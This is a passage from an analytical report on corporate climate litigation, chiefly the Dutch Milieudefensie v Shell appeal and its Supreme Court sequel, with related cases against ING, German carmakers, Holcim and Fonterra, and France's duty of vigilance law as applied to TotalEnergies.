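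Many of the figures came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Both parties had questioned how much these models could prove. Milieudefensie argued that in the models, developing countries give up coal unrealistically fast, which leaves too much room for oil and gas in rich countries, and that the court should therefore set a stricter standard than the models suggested. The court replied that even if the models were wrong in this way, that did not establish the right figure. Milieudefensie's criticism also gave the judges another reason to be cautious about using the models.

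The hardest question for the court is why it did not order even the smallest cut that Milieudefensie had asked for, 25 percent. Both ranges that Milieudefensie calculated start above that. In Urgenda, the Supreme Court had faced a similar spread of 25 to 40 percent for industrialised countries by 2020 and had treated the lowest figure as the minimum that the Dutch state owed its residents. Tigre and Hesselman think the court saw a weaker consensus for Shell than there had been for the Netherlands. The figures in the table support this reading, since both IEA figures for gas and both EU figures that Shell submitted are below 25 percent. Most of the figures for oil alone are above 25 percent, but the claim covered Shell's emissions as a whole. The range in Urgenda was also for countries like the Netherlands, and the 25 percent was in line with the state's own targets for later years, whereas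 no comparable body had published a range for companies like Shell.

Milieudefensie also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious harm. The court held that the principle deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an action. For example, the principle could justify limiting emissions even if nobody knew whether CO2 warmed the planet. The court had no doubt about the consequences of CO2 emissions, but it was uncertain about the legal standard, meaning how much of the necessary cut Shell had to make. It held that the principle does not allow a judge to resolve that kind of uncertainty at a private party's expense.

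This distinction also explains why the court did not estimate a figure. Judges often estimate uncertain facts, such as the income an injured person would have earned. But a judge who picks a number between 12 and 74 percent for an oil company is deciding how to share out the burden of cutting emissions, and the court found nothing in the evidence to guide that decision. Stibbe concludes that it is essentially up to the legislature to say which sector must cut how much, and by when.

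### Would an order have reduced global emissions?

The court also considered whether an order on scope 3 emissions would achieve anything, though it did not need to. Shell argued that it would not, for two reasons.

Shell's first argument was that customers decide what fuel to burn, how much, and from whom to buy it, and that Shell lawfully meets a demand others create. The court held that this argument "does not hold water". EU legislation and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies both rest on the premise that companies have some responsibility for scope 3 emissions, and guidance exists on how to influence customers' choices. The court conceded that Shell's power over its customers might be limited, but said the duty covers only Shell's own actions and doesn't make it liable for theirs.

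Shell also made the substitution argument, that if it stopped selling a fuel, someone else would sell it instead. The argument succeeded because Shell sells far more fuel than it produces. It buys oil and gas from other producers and resells them, and under the accounting rules the emissions from burning that fuel count towards Shell's scope 3 total. The judgment gives the figures for 2019, the base year of the claim.

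| Shell's emissions in 2019 | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | 80 |
| Scope 3: customers burning fuel that Shell produced | 564 |
| Scope 3: customers burning fuel that others produced and Shell resold | 708 |
| Scope 3: purchased goods, services and energy-related activities | 280 |
| Total (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding) | 1,631 |

A 45 percent cut from 1,631 million tonnes is about 734 million. If Shell stopped reselling other producers' fuel, its reported emissions would fall by 708 million tonnes. Shell already planned to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by about 38 million tonnes, which brings the total to 746 million, or 46 percent. Shell could therefore have met the target without reducing its own production, while the other producers kept pumping the same oil and sold it through other traders.

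Shell's emissions had already fallen to 1,204 million tonnes by 2023, so it had about 307 million tonnes left to cut, which it could have done by ending a little over half of its remaining resale business. Some of the earlier cuts were doubtful in the same way, because selling an oil field moves its emissions to the buyer's accounts. Emissions from fuel that Shell both produced and sold fell by 43 percent between 2019 and 2023, compared with 21 percent for resold fuel, and the court attributed the difference to Shell's sale of production activities.

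Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in its claim, so a court dismisses the claim if the order sought would make no relevant difference. The district court had let Shell choose how to comply, and Milieudefensie had not appealed against that. The Court of Appeal therefore had to assume that Shell might comply by ending resale. An order that Shell could meet without helping the climate would not protect the residents of the Netherlands, so Milieudefensie had no legal interest in it.

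The parties disagreed about whether other traders would take over Shell's sales. Shell's economist, Richard Druce, cited the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a large energy trader. It disrupted the spot market, where traders buy oil for immediate delivery, for only a few months. Milieudefensie replied that Enron had been little more than a middleman, whereas Shell's trading arm has tankers, refineries and storage terminals, and lends money to independent producers. It claimed that Enron had earned about $1 on each barrel it traded and Shell about $86. The court dismissed the comparison because the $86 also had to cover Shell's exploration and production costs. It added that Shell could sell less fuel and still rent out its ships and storage to whoever took over the sales.

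Milieudefensie's experts also cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences. It estimated that worldwide consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels for each barrel not extracted, the same estimate the district court had used. The Court of Appeal considered this a different measure, because a whole country would be limiting production, while the order would limit one company's sales. Milieudefensie lastly argued that an order would deter other investors from fossil fuels, which the court found too speculative.

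The two courts disagreed less about substitution than it seems, although Tigre and Hesselman see a direct contradiction between them. The district court's evidence was about leaving oil in the ground. The Court of Appeal accepted that limiting production may reduce emissions, and said that other companies would find it harder to replace lost production than lost sales. The judgment therefore gives little support to an oil company that defends its drilling by saying that someone else would drill instead. In *The indirect horizontal effect of human rights*, Lara Douvartzidis of the Net Zero Lawyers Alliance relates the Court of Appeal's comments on production to possible future cases on new fossil fuel projects.

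The court's reasoning on scope 3 has a weak point: it considered only whether Shell could comply without cutting overall emissions, not whether it probably would. Reselling fuel is a large and profitable business, so Shell might well have preferred a mixture of measures, some of which would have cut overall emissions. On scopes 1 and 2, the court did consider what Shell was likely to do. Milieudefensie lost on both questions, partly because it had to prove its case on each.

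### Shell's own targets as a defence

The claim on scopes 1 and 2 failed for a simpler reason. A Dutch court can order a company to prevent a future breach only if there is a threat of one. Shell said there was none, because it already had a target of halving its scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2016 and 2030. Milieudefensie acknowledged that this was the same as a 48 percent cut from 2019, more than the 45 percent it wanted.

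Milieudefensie argued that the target guaranteed nothing, because Shell had changed its climate policy before. The judgment records those changes in detail. Starting in 2020, Shell used 2016 as the baseline for the cuts in the second and third columns of this table.

| Date | Scopes 1 and 2 | Carbon intensity of the energy Shell sells | Related plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | – | About 20% lower by 2035 and 50% by 2050 | – |
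| April 2020 | Net zero by 2050 or earlier | 30% lower by 2035 and 65% by 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 50% lower by 2030 | 20% lower by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 100% by 2050 | Oil production to fall by 1–2% a year until 2030 |
| 2023 | No change | No change | Oil production to stay at about 1.4 million barrels a day until 2030 |
| 2024 | No change | 15–20% lower by 2030; 2035 target dropped; 2050 target kept | Customers' emissions from oil products 15–20% lower by 2030 than in 2021; sales of liquefied natural gas 20–30% higher by 2030 than in 2022 |

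Shell tightened its targets until 2021 and then began to loosen them. In 2023 it abandoned its plan to reduce oil production, saying it had already achieved the reduction by selling assets. It also dropped an expectation that about half its spending in 2025 would go to products and services with low or no emissions. When the judges asked about this, Shell said it had chosen a different measure after feedback from analysts and investors.

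In an earlier example, Shell said in a 1999 *Financial Times* advertisement that it was playing "a major part in the move from oil and gas", and presented a new renewable energy business. Shell dissolved that business in 2009 and announced that it would make no more large investments in wind and solar power.

The court nevertheless found no threatened breach on scopes 1 and 2. Shell had included the 50 percent target in its business plan and its filings with the US securities regulator, and had published how it planned to meet it. By the end of 2023, it had cut these emissions by 31 percent from 2016. To grant an order, the court would have had to find that Shell was still likely to miss a 45 percent cut by 2030. It held that the weakening of other targets could not alone justify that conclusion. The record supports the court, because none of the recorded revisions loosened the target for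 scopes 1 and 2.

In 2021 Shell's plans contained no target for 2030 that the district court could take into account, and the court inferred a threatened breach from them. By 2024 Shell had a target and seven years of falling emissions, and the claim failed. A company can therefore defend itself against a reduction order with a target that nobody can enforce, but only while the target is strict enough and the company is making progress. If Shell abandoned its target in 2027, a claimant could argue that a breach was now threatened, but would have to start a new case with three years left before the deadline and would still need to show that Shell had a duty to cut emissions by a particular percentage.

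Shell's scope 3 targets, by contrast, counted against it. The company had argued that it had no influence over its customers' emissions, and the court found this incompatible with having set targets for them. Setting targets only for its own operations would not have helped Shell much, since the court also relied on EU legislation and international guidelines to find that it had influence. The scope 3 targets did Shell little harm in the end, because showing that a company can influence emissions doesn't establish how far they must fall.

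Stibbe expects the ruling to make it harder for campaigners to attack a company's voluntary target as too weak, because they have no company-level percentage to compare it with. But companies also have no authoritative figure to show that they are doing enough. Stibbe says the substitution argument might also apply to scopes 1 and 2, a question the court did not need to answer. For example, a company that sells a refinery reduces its own emissions, but the refinery may emit as much as before under its new owner.

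### The remark about new oil and gas fields

Milieudefensie also argued, without relying on percentages, that Shell was breaching its duty by investing in new oil and gas fields. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, the world needs no new oil and gas projects with long lead times, only continued investment in existing fields and projects that companies have already approved.

The court described the concern as carbon lock-in. A new field, pipeline or gas terminal costs a lot to build, and the owner can recover the money only by using it. Once it exists, each additional barrel is cheap to produce, so the owner has a reason to keep producing for as long as possible and to sell at prices that cleaner alternatives struggle to match. Shell did not deny that this can happen. In a 2014 letter, it had assured investors that its reserves would not lose their value, partly because energy infrastructure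 lasts so long.

Shell's plans gave the argument some force. It expected to invest about $40 billion in producing oil and gas between 2023 and 2025, compared with $10–15 billion in low-carbon energy. It expected to invest roughly another $60 billion in oil and gas by 2030. Some of this money only keeps production steady, since a field's output falls by about 5 percent a year without investment. But from 2024 to 2030, Shell planned to put between 50 and 60 percent of its capital expenditure on oil and gas production into fields that were not yet producing. It expected about a quarter of its output in 2030 to come from some 80 fields that had not been producing in 2021.

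In paragraph 7.61 the court found it plausible that meeting the Paris goals will require limits on the supply of fossil fuels as well as on demand. It said oil and gas companies can reasonably be expected to consider how new production might hold back the energy transition, and that Shell's planned investments "may be at odds with this". It left the question open because Milieudefensie had asked for a cut in emissions, not a halt to new fields.

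Tigre and Hesselman take this as a hint that developing entirely new fields is undesirable and possibly illegal. That is a little strong, since the court described a duty to take certain consequences into account, and a company might do so and still decide to drill. Stibbe doubts that a ban would survive the substitution argument, because governments grant the right to explore for oil and gas, and if Shell doesn't bid, another company will. This objection is serious for a field that several companies want, but weaker where few others have the money or skills to develop it. The court had also said that lost production is harder to replace than lost sales. Milieudefensie has since begun a second case against Shell, described in a summary of its summons (Milieudefensie, 2026).

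### A loss or a partial gain?

Milieudefensie lost the order, won no declaration, and had to pay about €12,000 in legal costs. Nollkaemper (2024), in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, attributes the defeat largely to Milieudefensie's litigation strategy. He argues that asking only for a percentage prevented the court from ruling on new fields, or on whether Shell was doing enough about its scope 3 emissions by some other standard. He thinks a differently worded claim might well have produced a major precedent.

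The history of the case supports him. Milieudefensie had also asked the district court to declare that Shell must cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement and the best available science, without specifying a figure. The court dismissed that request but granted the 45 percent order, and Milieudefensie, having won what it most wanted, did not appeal. Three years later the Court of Appeal accepted much of the reasoning behind such a declaration, but it treated the case as a dispute about whether Shell had to cut emissions by 45, 35 or 25 percent. A declaration without a number would have been harder to enforce, because Shell could have said that its existing plans already satisfied it.

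Milieudefensie describes the ruling as a solid basis for new lawsuits, and lists the duty of large polluters to protect human rights among the points it can build on. Milieudefensie has an interest in saying so because it lost the appeal, but some scholars agree. Mussi (2026), in *Is the Glass Half Full?*, argues that judges may be readier to stop companies from expanding fossil fuel production than to dictate how fast they must cut emissions. She also expects claimants to use EU legislation increasingly to show what a careful company does. Nollkaemper goes further, calling the EU's due diligence directive the legal framework that will determine what Shell must do.

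Mussi cautions that little of this will transfer automatically to other countries. Tort law elsewhere may lack a standard as open as the Dutch one, and courts may want explicit legislation before they judge companies by human rights.

EJIL: Talk!, which calls the ruling "self-restrained", draws the broader conclusion that dividing a global reduction among thousands of companies requires someone who can deal with all of them at once. A court hears two sides in one dispute and can bind only those parties, while a cut by one company may lead to higher emissions at another. The Court of Appeal did not go that far. It rejected the idea that climate policy is off limits to civil judges, and it based its refusal to set a percentage on "the available figures", which leaves open whether better figures would have changed the result. Even with better figures, Milieudefensie would have had to word its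 claim so that Shell could not comply simply by letting someone else sell the fuel.

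## New attempts to obtain specific targets through tort law

The Dutch Supreme Court now has to decide whether a judge who finds that Shell must cut its emissions also has to say by how much. Milieudefensie has appealed to get a percentage, ideally the 45 percent it won in 2021. Shell won in 2024, but the court made some findings against it, mainly about its duty of care. Shell has filed a cross-appeal, so Milieudefensie could lose those findings too.

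In this kind of review, called cassation, the judges assess whether the Court of Appeal applied the law correctly and explained its factual findings adequately, and they accept no new evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). After the hearing on 22 May 2026, the parties had one more round of written submissions. An Advocate General, an independent adviser to the court, then gives an opinion, which the judges may reject. Chambers expected the opinion in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, and it had apparently not appeared by early December. The judgment should follow in 2027, but it may not end the case, because the Supreme Court can put questions to the EU's Court of Justice or send the case back to a court of appeal.

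### Did the appeal court switch standards?

Milieudefensie argues that the Court of Appeal applied a narrower standard when defining Shell's duty than when deciding that the duty existed. The court found the duty by weighing human rights, the seriousness of the danger, Shell's history and international guidelines for companies. In Milieudefensie's view, it then defined the duty by looking only for a scientific consensus on an emissions reduction percentage for a company like Shell. In *Notes of the Oral Arguments*, Fruytier and Cox (2026) argue for the claimants that whether a company has a duty and what it must do to comply are "two sides of the same normative coin", so a judge should answer both questions from the same legal sources.

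Those sources contain no figure for Shell, so the lawyers use them to choose between scientific scenarios. They argue that the scenarios differ because modellers make different assumptions, not because scientists disagree. Modellers look, to varying degrees, for the cheapest way to stay within 1.5°C. Some assume that developing countries will give up coal very quickly, or that the world will later use uncertain technologies on a huge scale, and either assumption leaves more room for oil and gas until 2030. The lawyers say a court should reject such scenarios because human rights require effective protection and because the scenarios shift the burden onto younger generations. They say that oil and gas fall by close to 45 percent or more in the fairer and more realistic scenarios. Even the scenarios most favourable to the industry require a cut of about 30 percent, which the lawyers call the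 absolute minimum.

They support that minimum with a short calculation. Oil and gas cause 48 percent of global CO2 emissions, and other sources cause 52 percent. Suppose total emissions must fall by 45 percent and emissions from other sources fall by 60 percent. The cut from other sources provides 31.2 of the 45 percentage points (0.60 × 52), so oil and gas must provide the remaining 13.8, or 28.75 percent of their own emissions. The result depends heavily on the assumed 60 percent.

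| Cut in all other emissions | Cut left for oil and gas |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39.6% |
| 60% (the lawyers' assumption) | 28.75% |
| 70% | 17.9% |

The lawyers chose 60 percent because it is well above the global average. But coal accounts for about 33 of the 52 points, and in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios the use of coal without carbon capture falls faster than that. Milieudefensie would reply that this is too much to expect of poor countries that depend on coal. That may be right, but it depends on who should bear the burden, which the Court of Appeal felt unable to decide.

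Milieudefensie has a stronger argument about legal method. Judges regularly turn "reasonable care" into specific requirements without a scientific consensus on what they should be. But besides the science, the Court of Appeal considered voluntary standards and the principle that rich countries should cut emissions faster, and found no figure for Shell in either. If the Supreme Court regards that finding as an assessment of the evidence, it will have little reason to interfere.

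An order at the 30 percent minimum would also require only a small further cut in Shell's reported emissions, which fell by 26 percent between 2019 and 2023. Shell would have to cut about 62 million tonnes more, or 5 percent of the 2023 total. It had already passed the 25 percent cut that Milieudefensie requested as its lowest fallback, partly by selling assets.

Shell agrees that climate change needs urgent action and accepts that it has a role to play. But it says the order Milieudefensie wants has no legal basis, would be ineffective and would create conflicting rules across Europe. It says Milieudefensie is "effectively asking the courts to design climate policy". Shell also argues that the order could hinder a secure energy transition. Fruytier and Cox answer that dependence on oil and gas threatens energy security, and point to the 2022 gas crisis and the 2026 crisis that followed the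 closure of the Strait of Hormuz. They cite a British government advisory committee's calculation that the country's whole transition would cost about as much as one fossil fuel crisis. Recent events may make the public more receptive to this argument, but the Supreme Court cannot treat them as new evidence.

Winning on the percentage would not be enough for Milieudefensie, because the Court of Appeal had separate reasons for dismissing the claim. On scopes 1 and 2 it found no threatened breach, and on scope 3 it accepted the substitution argument, that the Shell group's emissions could fall without any fall in global emissions. Milieudefensie therefore also needs to show that an order would be effective. At the hearing, its lawyers said an order would be effective because it would lower the group's emissions, but that does not answer the court's objection. The claimants say more about effectiveness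 in their written submissions.

### A second case, about new fields

In May 2026, Chambers reports, Milieudefensie brought a second case against Shell in the Amsterdam District Court, without waiting for the Supreme Court to rule in the first. According to Shell, Milieudefensie had first written to the company in May 2025 and wrote again on 20 February 2026. Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*, a reposted Dutch news report, traces the case to a statement Shell made to investors in March 2025. Milieudefensie argues that Shell's ambition to extract and sell more fossil fuels conflicts with the duty the Court of Appeal found in 2024, and says Shell has an interest in 700 oil and gas fields that are not yet producing.

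Chambers reports that Milieudefensie's main demand is for the court to prohibit Shell from producing oil and gas from fields that received a final investment decision after 1 January 2022, and from selling those fields. A company makes this decision when it commits the money to develop a field. The cut-off date fits the International Energy Agency's 2021 scenario, which needed no new projects with long lead times, but it also means that Shell would have to stop producing from some fields in which it has already invested.

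This demand avoids several of the problems that defeated the first claim. A judge can tell whether Shell is producing from a particular field without needing a percentage. Shell could not comply by selling the fields or, because the ban covers production, by giving up its resale business. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*, a commentary by a Dutch law firm, describes the case as part of a wider trend of claimants asking for specific preventive conduct instead of abstract outcomes.

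The substitution argument is weaker here but still applies. Suppose Shell leaves a field undeveloped that would have produced 100,000 barrels a day. Under the estimate that both courts in the first case considered, producers elsewhere would replace some of that oil, and world consumption would fall by 20,000 to 60,000 barrels a day. There could be no reduction at all if another company developed the same field, and a ban on selling the field would not always prevent this. Oil companies often share a field, and their agreements may let the other partners go ahead if one refuses. A government can also take back an unused licence and award it again. Milieudefensie would do best to concentrate on fields where Shell's participation is hard to replace.

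Milieudefensie also has to show that producing from these fields breaches Shell's duty. The Court of Appeal left that question open in 2024, and its remark about new fields does not bind the Amsterdam court. The Court of Appeal also refused to treat the International Energy Agency's scenario as a legal standard for a company. Milieudefensie might find it easier to persuade a court that Shell must consider the climate effects of each new field than that every field approved after a certain date is unlawful.

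The new case also asks for emissions targets for 2035, 2040 and 2050, which give the courts more time. If the Supreme Court rules in 2027 and sends the first case back, little time will remain before the 2030 deadline in that case. The later dates also make it easier to show a threatened breach, because Shell dropped its 2035 intensity target in 2024 and its target for scopes 1 and 2 ends in 2030. In a note to investors published on the day of the Supreme Court hearing, Shell stated that its business plans cannot reflect its 2050 net-zero target because 2050 is beyond its planning period. It added that there is a significant risk it will miss the target if society is not net zero by then. A similar note helped the claimants in 2021. But a court that sets a target for 2035 still has to choose a figure, and Milieudefensie's best hope of getting one is a Supreme Court ruling on how lower courts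 should choose it.

Shell may also contest the court's power to hear the case, since it moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022. Milieudefensie argues that it can sue anywhere in the Netherlands because climate damage occurs throughout the country. Chambers points out that this reasoning would let any campaign group sue any company in the world in the Netherlands, which would become a global centre for such cases. The move should have less effect on which law applies, since the district court found in 2021 that Rome II's ordinary rule would also lead to Dutch law for Dutch residents.

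### The case against ING

Milieudefensie sued ING, one of the largest Dutch banks, in March 2025. Nearly all of a bank's emissions are scope 3, and most of these come from the companies it lends to. Chambers reports that Milieudefensie wants ING to cut emissions both across its whole portfolio and within each sector, and to stop all new and existing financing related to new fossil fuel projects. ING filed its defence in February 2026, and the court has not yet ruled.

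Separate targets for each sector partly answer the objection that a global average is a poor guide for a particular company. A bank that lends to power companies, airlines and steelmakers could have a different target for each group. The evidence for sector-level cuts is better than the evidence for cuts by individual companies, although the 2024 judgment shows how much that evidence can vary even for oil and gas.

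Substitution may be a bigger problem for Milieudefensie here than in the new Shell case. A large oil company that loses a loan from ING can usually borrow elsewhere or issue bonds, and still develop the oil field. The effect would be greater for a smaller developer with few lenders, or if several banks withdrew at once, but the court can bind only ING. Milieudefensie will need evidence about how easily the borrowers could replace ING's loans.

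### Germany, Switzerland and New Zealand

On 23 March 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected two claims that executive directors of Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, had brought against BMW and Mercedes-Benz in September 2021. According to Freshfields' *German Federal Court of Justice Dismisses Landmark Climate Claims*, these were the first climate cases against companies to reach the country's highest civil court. The claimants had already lost in Munich and Stuttgart, at first instance and on appeal.

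The claimants built their case on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court held that weak climate policy can violate people's future freedoms, because the state will later have to impose harsher restrictions. They applied this reasoning to companies, arguing that each carmaker has a limited CO2 budget under the Paris Agreement and that exceeding it helps make those restrictions necessary. This, they said, would infringe their general right of personality, which protects individual freedom. They asked for a ban on selling new combustion-engine cars after 31 October 2030, or earlier if emissions passed certain thresholds.

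The court held that no law gives an individual company or sector a binding CO2 budget. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *No right to early combustion engine phase-out* (2026), the court also reasoned that any future restrictions would be the legislature's responsibility, not the carmakers'. It added that the companies were complying with an EU regulation that limits emissions from new cars and aims to end them by 2035, and that this left no room for a judge to impose a stricter timetable.

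*Q&A zur Entscheidung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum vorzeitigen „Verbrenner-Aus“*, by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), criticises the ruling. ECCHR supports people who bring climate claims against companies. It argues that the EU regulation limits only the average emissions of a manufacturer's new cars, not the total. This is a fair point, since a carmaker can meet an average and still emit more by selling more cars, as with any intensity target. But it matters less because emissions from new cars are planned to end in 2035. ECCHR also says that Germany has already used up its carbon budget for 1.5°C, so the only remaining question is how quickly large emitters must cut. A court would still have to decide how quickly each one must cut, and an exhausted national budget doesn't determine that.

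Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private-Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026) concludes that courts cannot force companies to take far-reaching climate measures without an explicit legal basis. ECCHR thinks the ruling covers only claims about future restrictions on freedom, not claims by people harmed by climate change itself. The narrower reading fits the case before the court. But any German claimant seeking a specific emissions cut from a company will have to address the court's reasoning about budgets.

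The German and Dutch courts disagree about whether a company that obeys climate legislation can have further legal duties, partly because the EU has set a timetable for cars but no required cut for an oil company. Both agree that a judge cannot simply derive one company's share from a national or global total.

In Asmania v Holcim, four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari are suing the cement company Holcim in Switzerland. They say that rising seas flood their homes and threaten their livelihoods, and that Holcim's emissions contribute to this and so violate their personality rights under Swiss law. They want Holcim to cut its emissions from 2019 levels by 43 percent by 2030 and 69 percent by 2040, pay compensation, and contribute to the cost of flood protection. In December 2025 the Cantonal Court of Zug agreed to hear the claim, and Holcim said it would appeal.

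ECCHR argues that the German ruling has no bearing on this case, because Swiss law applies and the islanders complain of actual and imminent damage. The injury they allege is more direct than the German claimants' was. The cuts they request are still open to challenge, because 43 and 69 percent are the IPCC's figures for global greenhouse gas emissions. Holcim can argue, as Shell did, that a global average does not show what one company must do, and cement is among the hardest products to make without emitting CO2. The islanders could still win compensation if the court refuses to order the cuts, because that claim does not depend on the percentages.

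In February 2024, New Zealand's Supreme Court allowed a climate claim to proceed without deciding whether it should succeed. Mike Smith, a Māori elder, had sued the dairy cooperative Fonterra and six other companies in energy, steel, mining and farming. He alleged public nuisance (unlawful interference with public rights), negligence and a new tort of contributing to damage to the climate system. He originally asked for an order requiring each company to reach net zero by 2030. The lower courts had thrown the case out before trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that judges should hear evidence before deciding whether the common law could cover such harm, and that New Zealand's climate legislation had not ruled this out.

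The government then moved to block Smith's claim through legislation before it could go to trial. If the government succeeds, no court will decide whether the companies owed Smith a duty or how much they would have had to cut their emissions.

| Defendant | Duty alleged | What the claimants want | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, first case | Unwritten standard of care, read with human rights | 45% cut by 2030 across scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Won in 2021, lost in 2024, now before the Supreme Court |
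| Shell, second case | The same standard | No production from newly approved fields; targets for 2035, 2040 and 2050 | Pending in Amsterdam |
| ING | A duty to cut the emissions it finances | Cuts for the portfolio and each sector; no financing linked to new fossil fuel projects | Pending; defence filed |
| BMW and Mercedes-Benz | Not to exceed a company CO2 budget | No new combustion-engine cars after October 2030 | Dismissed in March 2026 |
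| Holcim | Not to violate personality rights through emissions | 43% cut by 2030 and 69% by 2040; compensation and flood protection | Admitted in December 2025 |
| Fonterra and six others | Public nuisance, negligence and a new climate tort | Originally, net zero by 2030 | Allowed to proceed in 2024; government moved to block it |

### Should courts or legislatures set the targets?

No final judgment in these cases has required a company to cut its emissions by a particular amount. Those who think this is right argue that only a legislature can divide a national or global cut among all companies. It can compare the burdens on steelworkers, drivers and farmers, consult the people affected, and change the figures when circumstances change. The German court also reasoned that, under the constitution, weighing climate protection against economic and social interests is the legislature's job.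 Shell's warning about conflicting rules also has some merit, because a Dutch court might order a cut that a German court would refuse to order.

Milieudefensie (2026) answers that without a concrete target, Shell's obligations are too open-ended to enforce. Its lawyers, Fruytier and Cox, add that legislatures are badly placed to control multinational companies, because a state can regulate only within its own territory and a company can threaten to move. The UN's work on business and human rights calls this problem a governance gap. Fruytier and Cox also say that companies use their wealth to influence the rules. By their figures, Shell spends about €50 million a year on political lobbying around the world and a similar amount on influencing public opinion. They cite a finding by John Ruggie, who drew up the UN Guiding Principles, that companies together spend 30 times as much on lobbying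 as trade unions and civil society organisations.

These are good reasons to distrust a company that asks everyone to wait for legislation while lobbying against it, but a judge can't use them to choose between 20 and 45 percent. Legislatures have also acted in some of the disputed areas, as the EU did with cars. The argument for judicial intervention is strongest where no legislation covers the conduct. After a Paris court ruled against TotalEnergies under the French vigilance law in June 2026, Sarliève (2026) asked in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* whether legislators will do their part.

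New Zealand's experience weakens the claim that judges take climate policy away from elected politicians. If parliament can cancel a tort claim, it still makes the final decision, and a court that recognises a new duty is only filling a gap in the law until parliament acts. But this also means that a favourable ruling gives claimants little security. Dutch claimants have somewhat more protection, because Dutch courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch parliament might therefore not be able to abolish a climate duty that judges had derived from the Convention.

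Milieudefensie is right that a court needs a number before it can order a company to reduce its total emissions. But tort law enforces many duties that have no number. Drivers must take reasonable care, and judges decide after an accident whether they did. People who sue over flood damage can likewise ask a court to decide whether a company acted carefully, without first establishing how much it should have cut its emissions. A court can also prohibit a specific act, such as opening an oil or gas field, if it finds that a careful company would not do it.

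## Laws that require a company to publish a climate plan

A legislature can require a company to have a climate plan without deciding what the plan must achieve. The statute lists what the plan must contain. The company writes the plan, publishes it and has to carry it out, and a court can intervene if the plan is missing or inadequate. Some recent statutes on AI safety frameworks take a similar form. This approach suits problems that legislators cannot regulate in detail, because a company knows its own operations better than they do. But it also lets the company write much of the standard it has to meet, so how strict the law is in practice depends largely on how closely a court will examine the plan.

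The main example is France's Duty of Vigilance Law of 27 March 2017, which later served as a model for an EU directive. In June 2026 a Paris court applied the French law to climate change for the first time, in a case against the oil and gas company TotalEnergies.

### What the French law requires

French legislators had in mind the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh where workshops made clothes for international brands. More than a thousand people died. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the brands were already expected to look for such dangers among their suppliers, and the 2017 law made part of that a legal duty.

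The French law covers companies that have had at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, for two financial years in a row, counting their subsidiaries. Each company must take reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. This duty covers harm caused by the activities of the company, the companies it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established relationship, but the law does not mention customers.

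A vigilance plan has five parts:

1. a risk map, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers
3. appropriate measures to reduce risks or prevent serious harm
4. a system for receiving warnings, set up in consultation with trade unions
5. a system for monitoring whether the measures work

Anyone who wants to challenge a plan in court must first send the company a formal notice to comply. If the company has not complied after three months, anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to order it to comply, and the court can add a penalty for each day of delay. A separate article allows claims for damages when a breach of the duty causes harm.

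French lawyers call this an obligation of means, which is much the same as a best-efforts obligation. A company with a careless plan can break the law before anyone is hurt, and a serious accident at a supplier's factory does not prove a violation.

### Six years to a first judgment

TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. That October, several associations and local authorities complained that the plan did not address climate change. The company replied that the law did not cover climate change, because it is a global problem with many causes, but agreed to discuss it. Its next plan covered scope 1 and 2 emissions but left out scope 3. The claimants sent a formal notice in June 2019 and sued in January 2020.

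The parties then spent more than four years arguing about whether the case could go ahead. In February 2022 it moved from Nanterre to Paris, because parliament had given the Paris court sole power to hear vigilance cases. In July 2023 a pre-trial judge dismissed it. According to Maria Antonia Tigre's commentary *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (Columbia Law School, 2026), the judge found the formal notice insufficient and thought the claimants had no particular interest in damage that affected the whole world.

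In June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal revived the case and allowed four associations (Notre Affaire à Tous, Sherpa, Zéa and France Nature Environnement) and the City of Paris to pursue it. The court excluded the other local authorities for not showing a specific interest of their own, but kept Paris because the city had shown that it was especially vulnerable to climate change.

The claimants counted six vigilance plans that TotalEnergies had published between the start of the lawsuit and the trial in February 2026. The court examined the latest, for 2024. When a company has to update its plan every year, the plan that claimants are challenging can change during the lawsuit, although TotalEnergies' plans had hardly changed on scope 3.

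The judges heard from a climatologist, three economists and the Public Prosecutor's Office, which can give its view in civil cases. The Office argued that the vigilance law does not cover climate change.

### Why customers' emissions belong in the plan

In its judgment of 25 June 2026, the Paris Court of Justice (2026) first had to decide whether "the environment" in the 2017 law includes the climate. TotalEnergies argued that the law covered specific dangers that a company can control, such as those at Rana Plaza, and that no company can prevent global warming on its own. It also said that climate information belonged in its sustainability report, which has separate rules.

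The court relied on the parliamentary record. Dominique Potier, who steered the bill through the National Assembly, had linked it to protecting the planet and to COP21, the conference that produced the Paris Agreement. The court also reasoned that climate change threatens human rights, which the law also protects, and that the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies cover greenhouse gas emissions. It answered the point about control by saying that the law requires a company to act only on the part of climate change to which it contributes. The court added that reporting emissions is a separate obligation from preventing harm.

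This is a reasonable reading of a broad word. A reference to COP21 in a parliamentary report is rather weak evidence that legislators meant to regulate oil companies' emissions, but the law does not exclude them.

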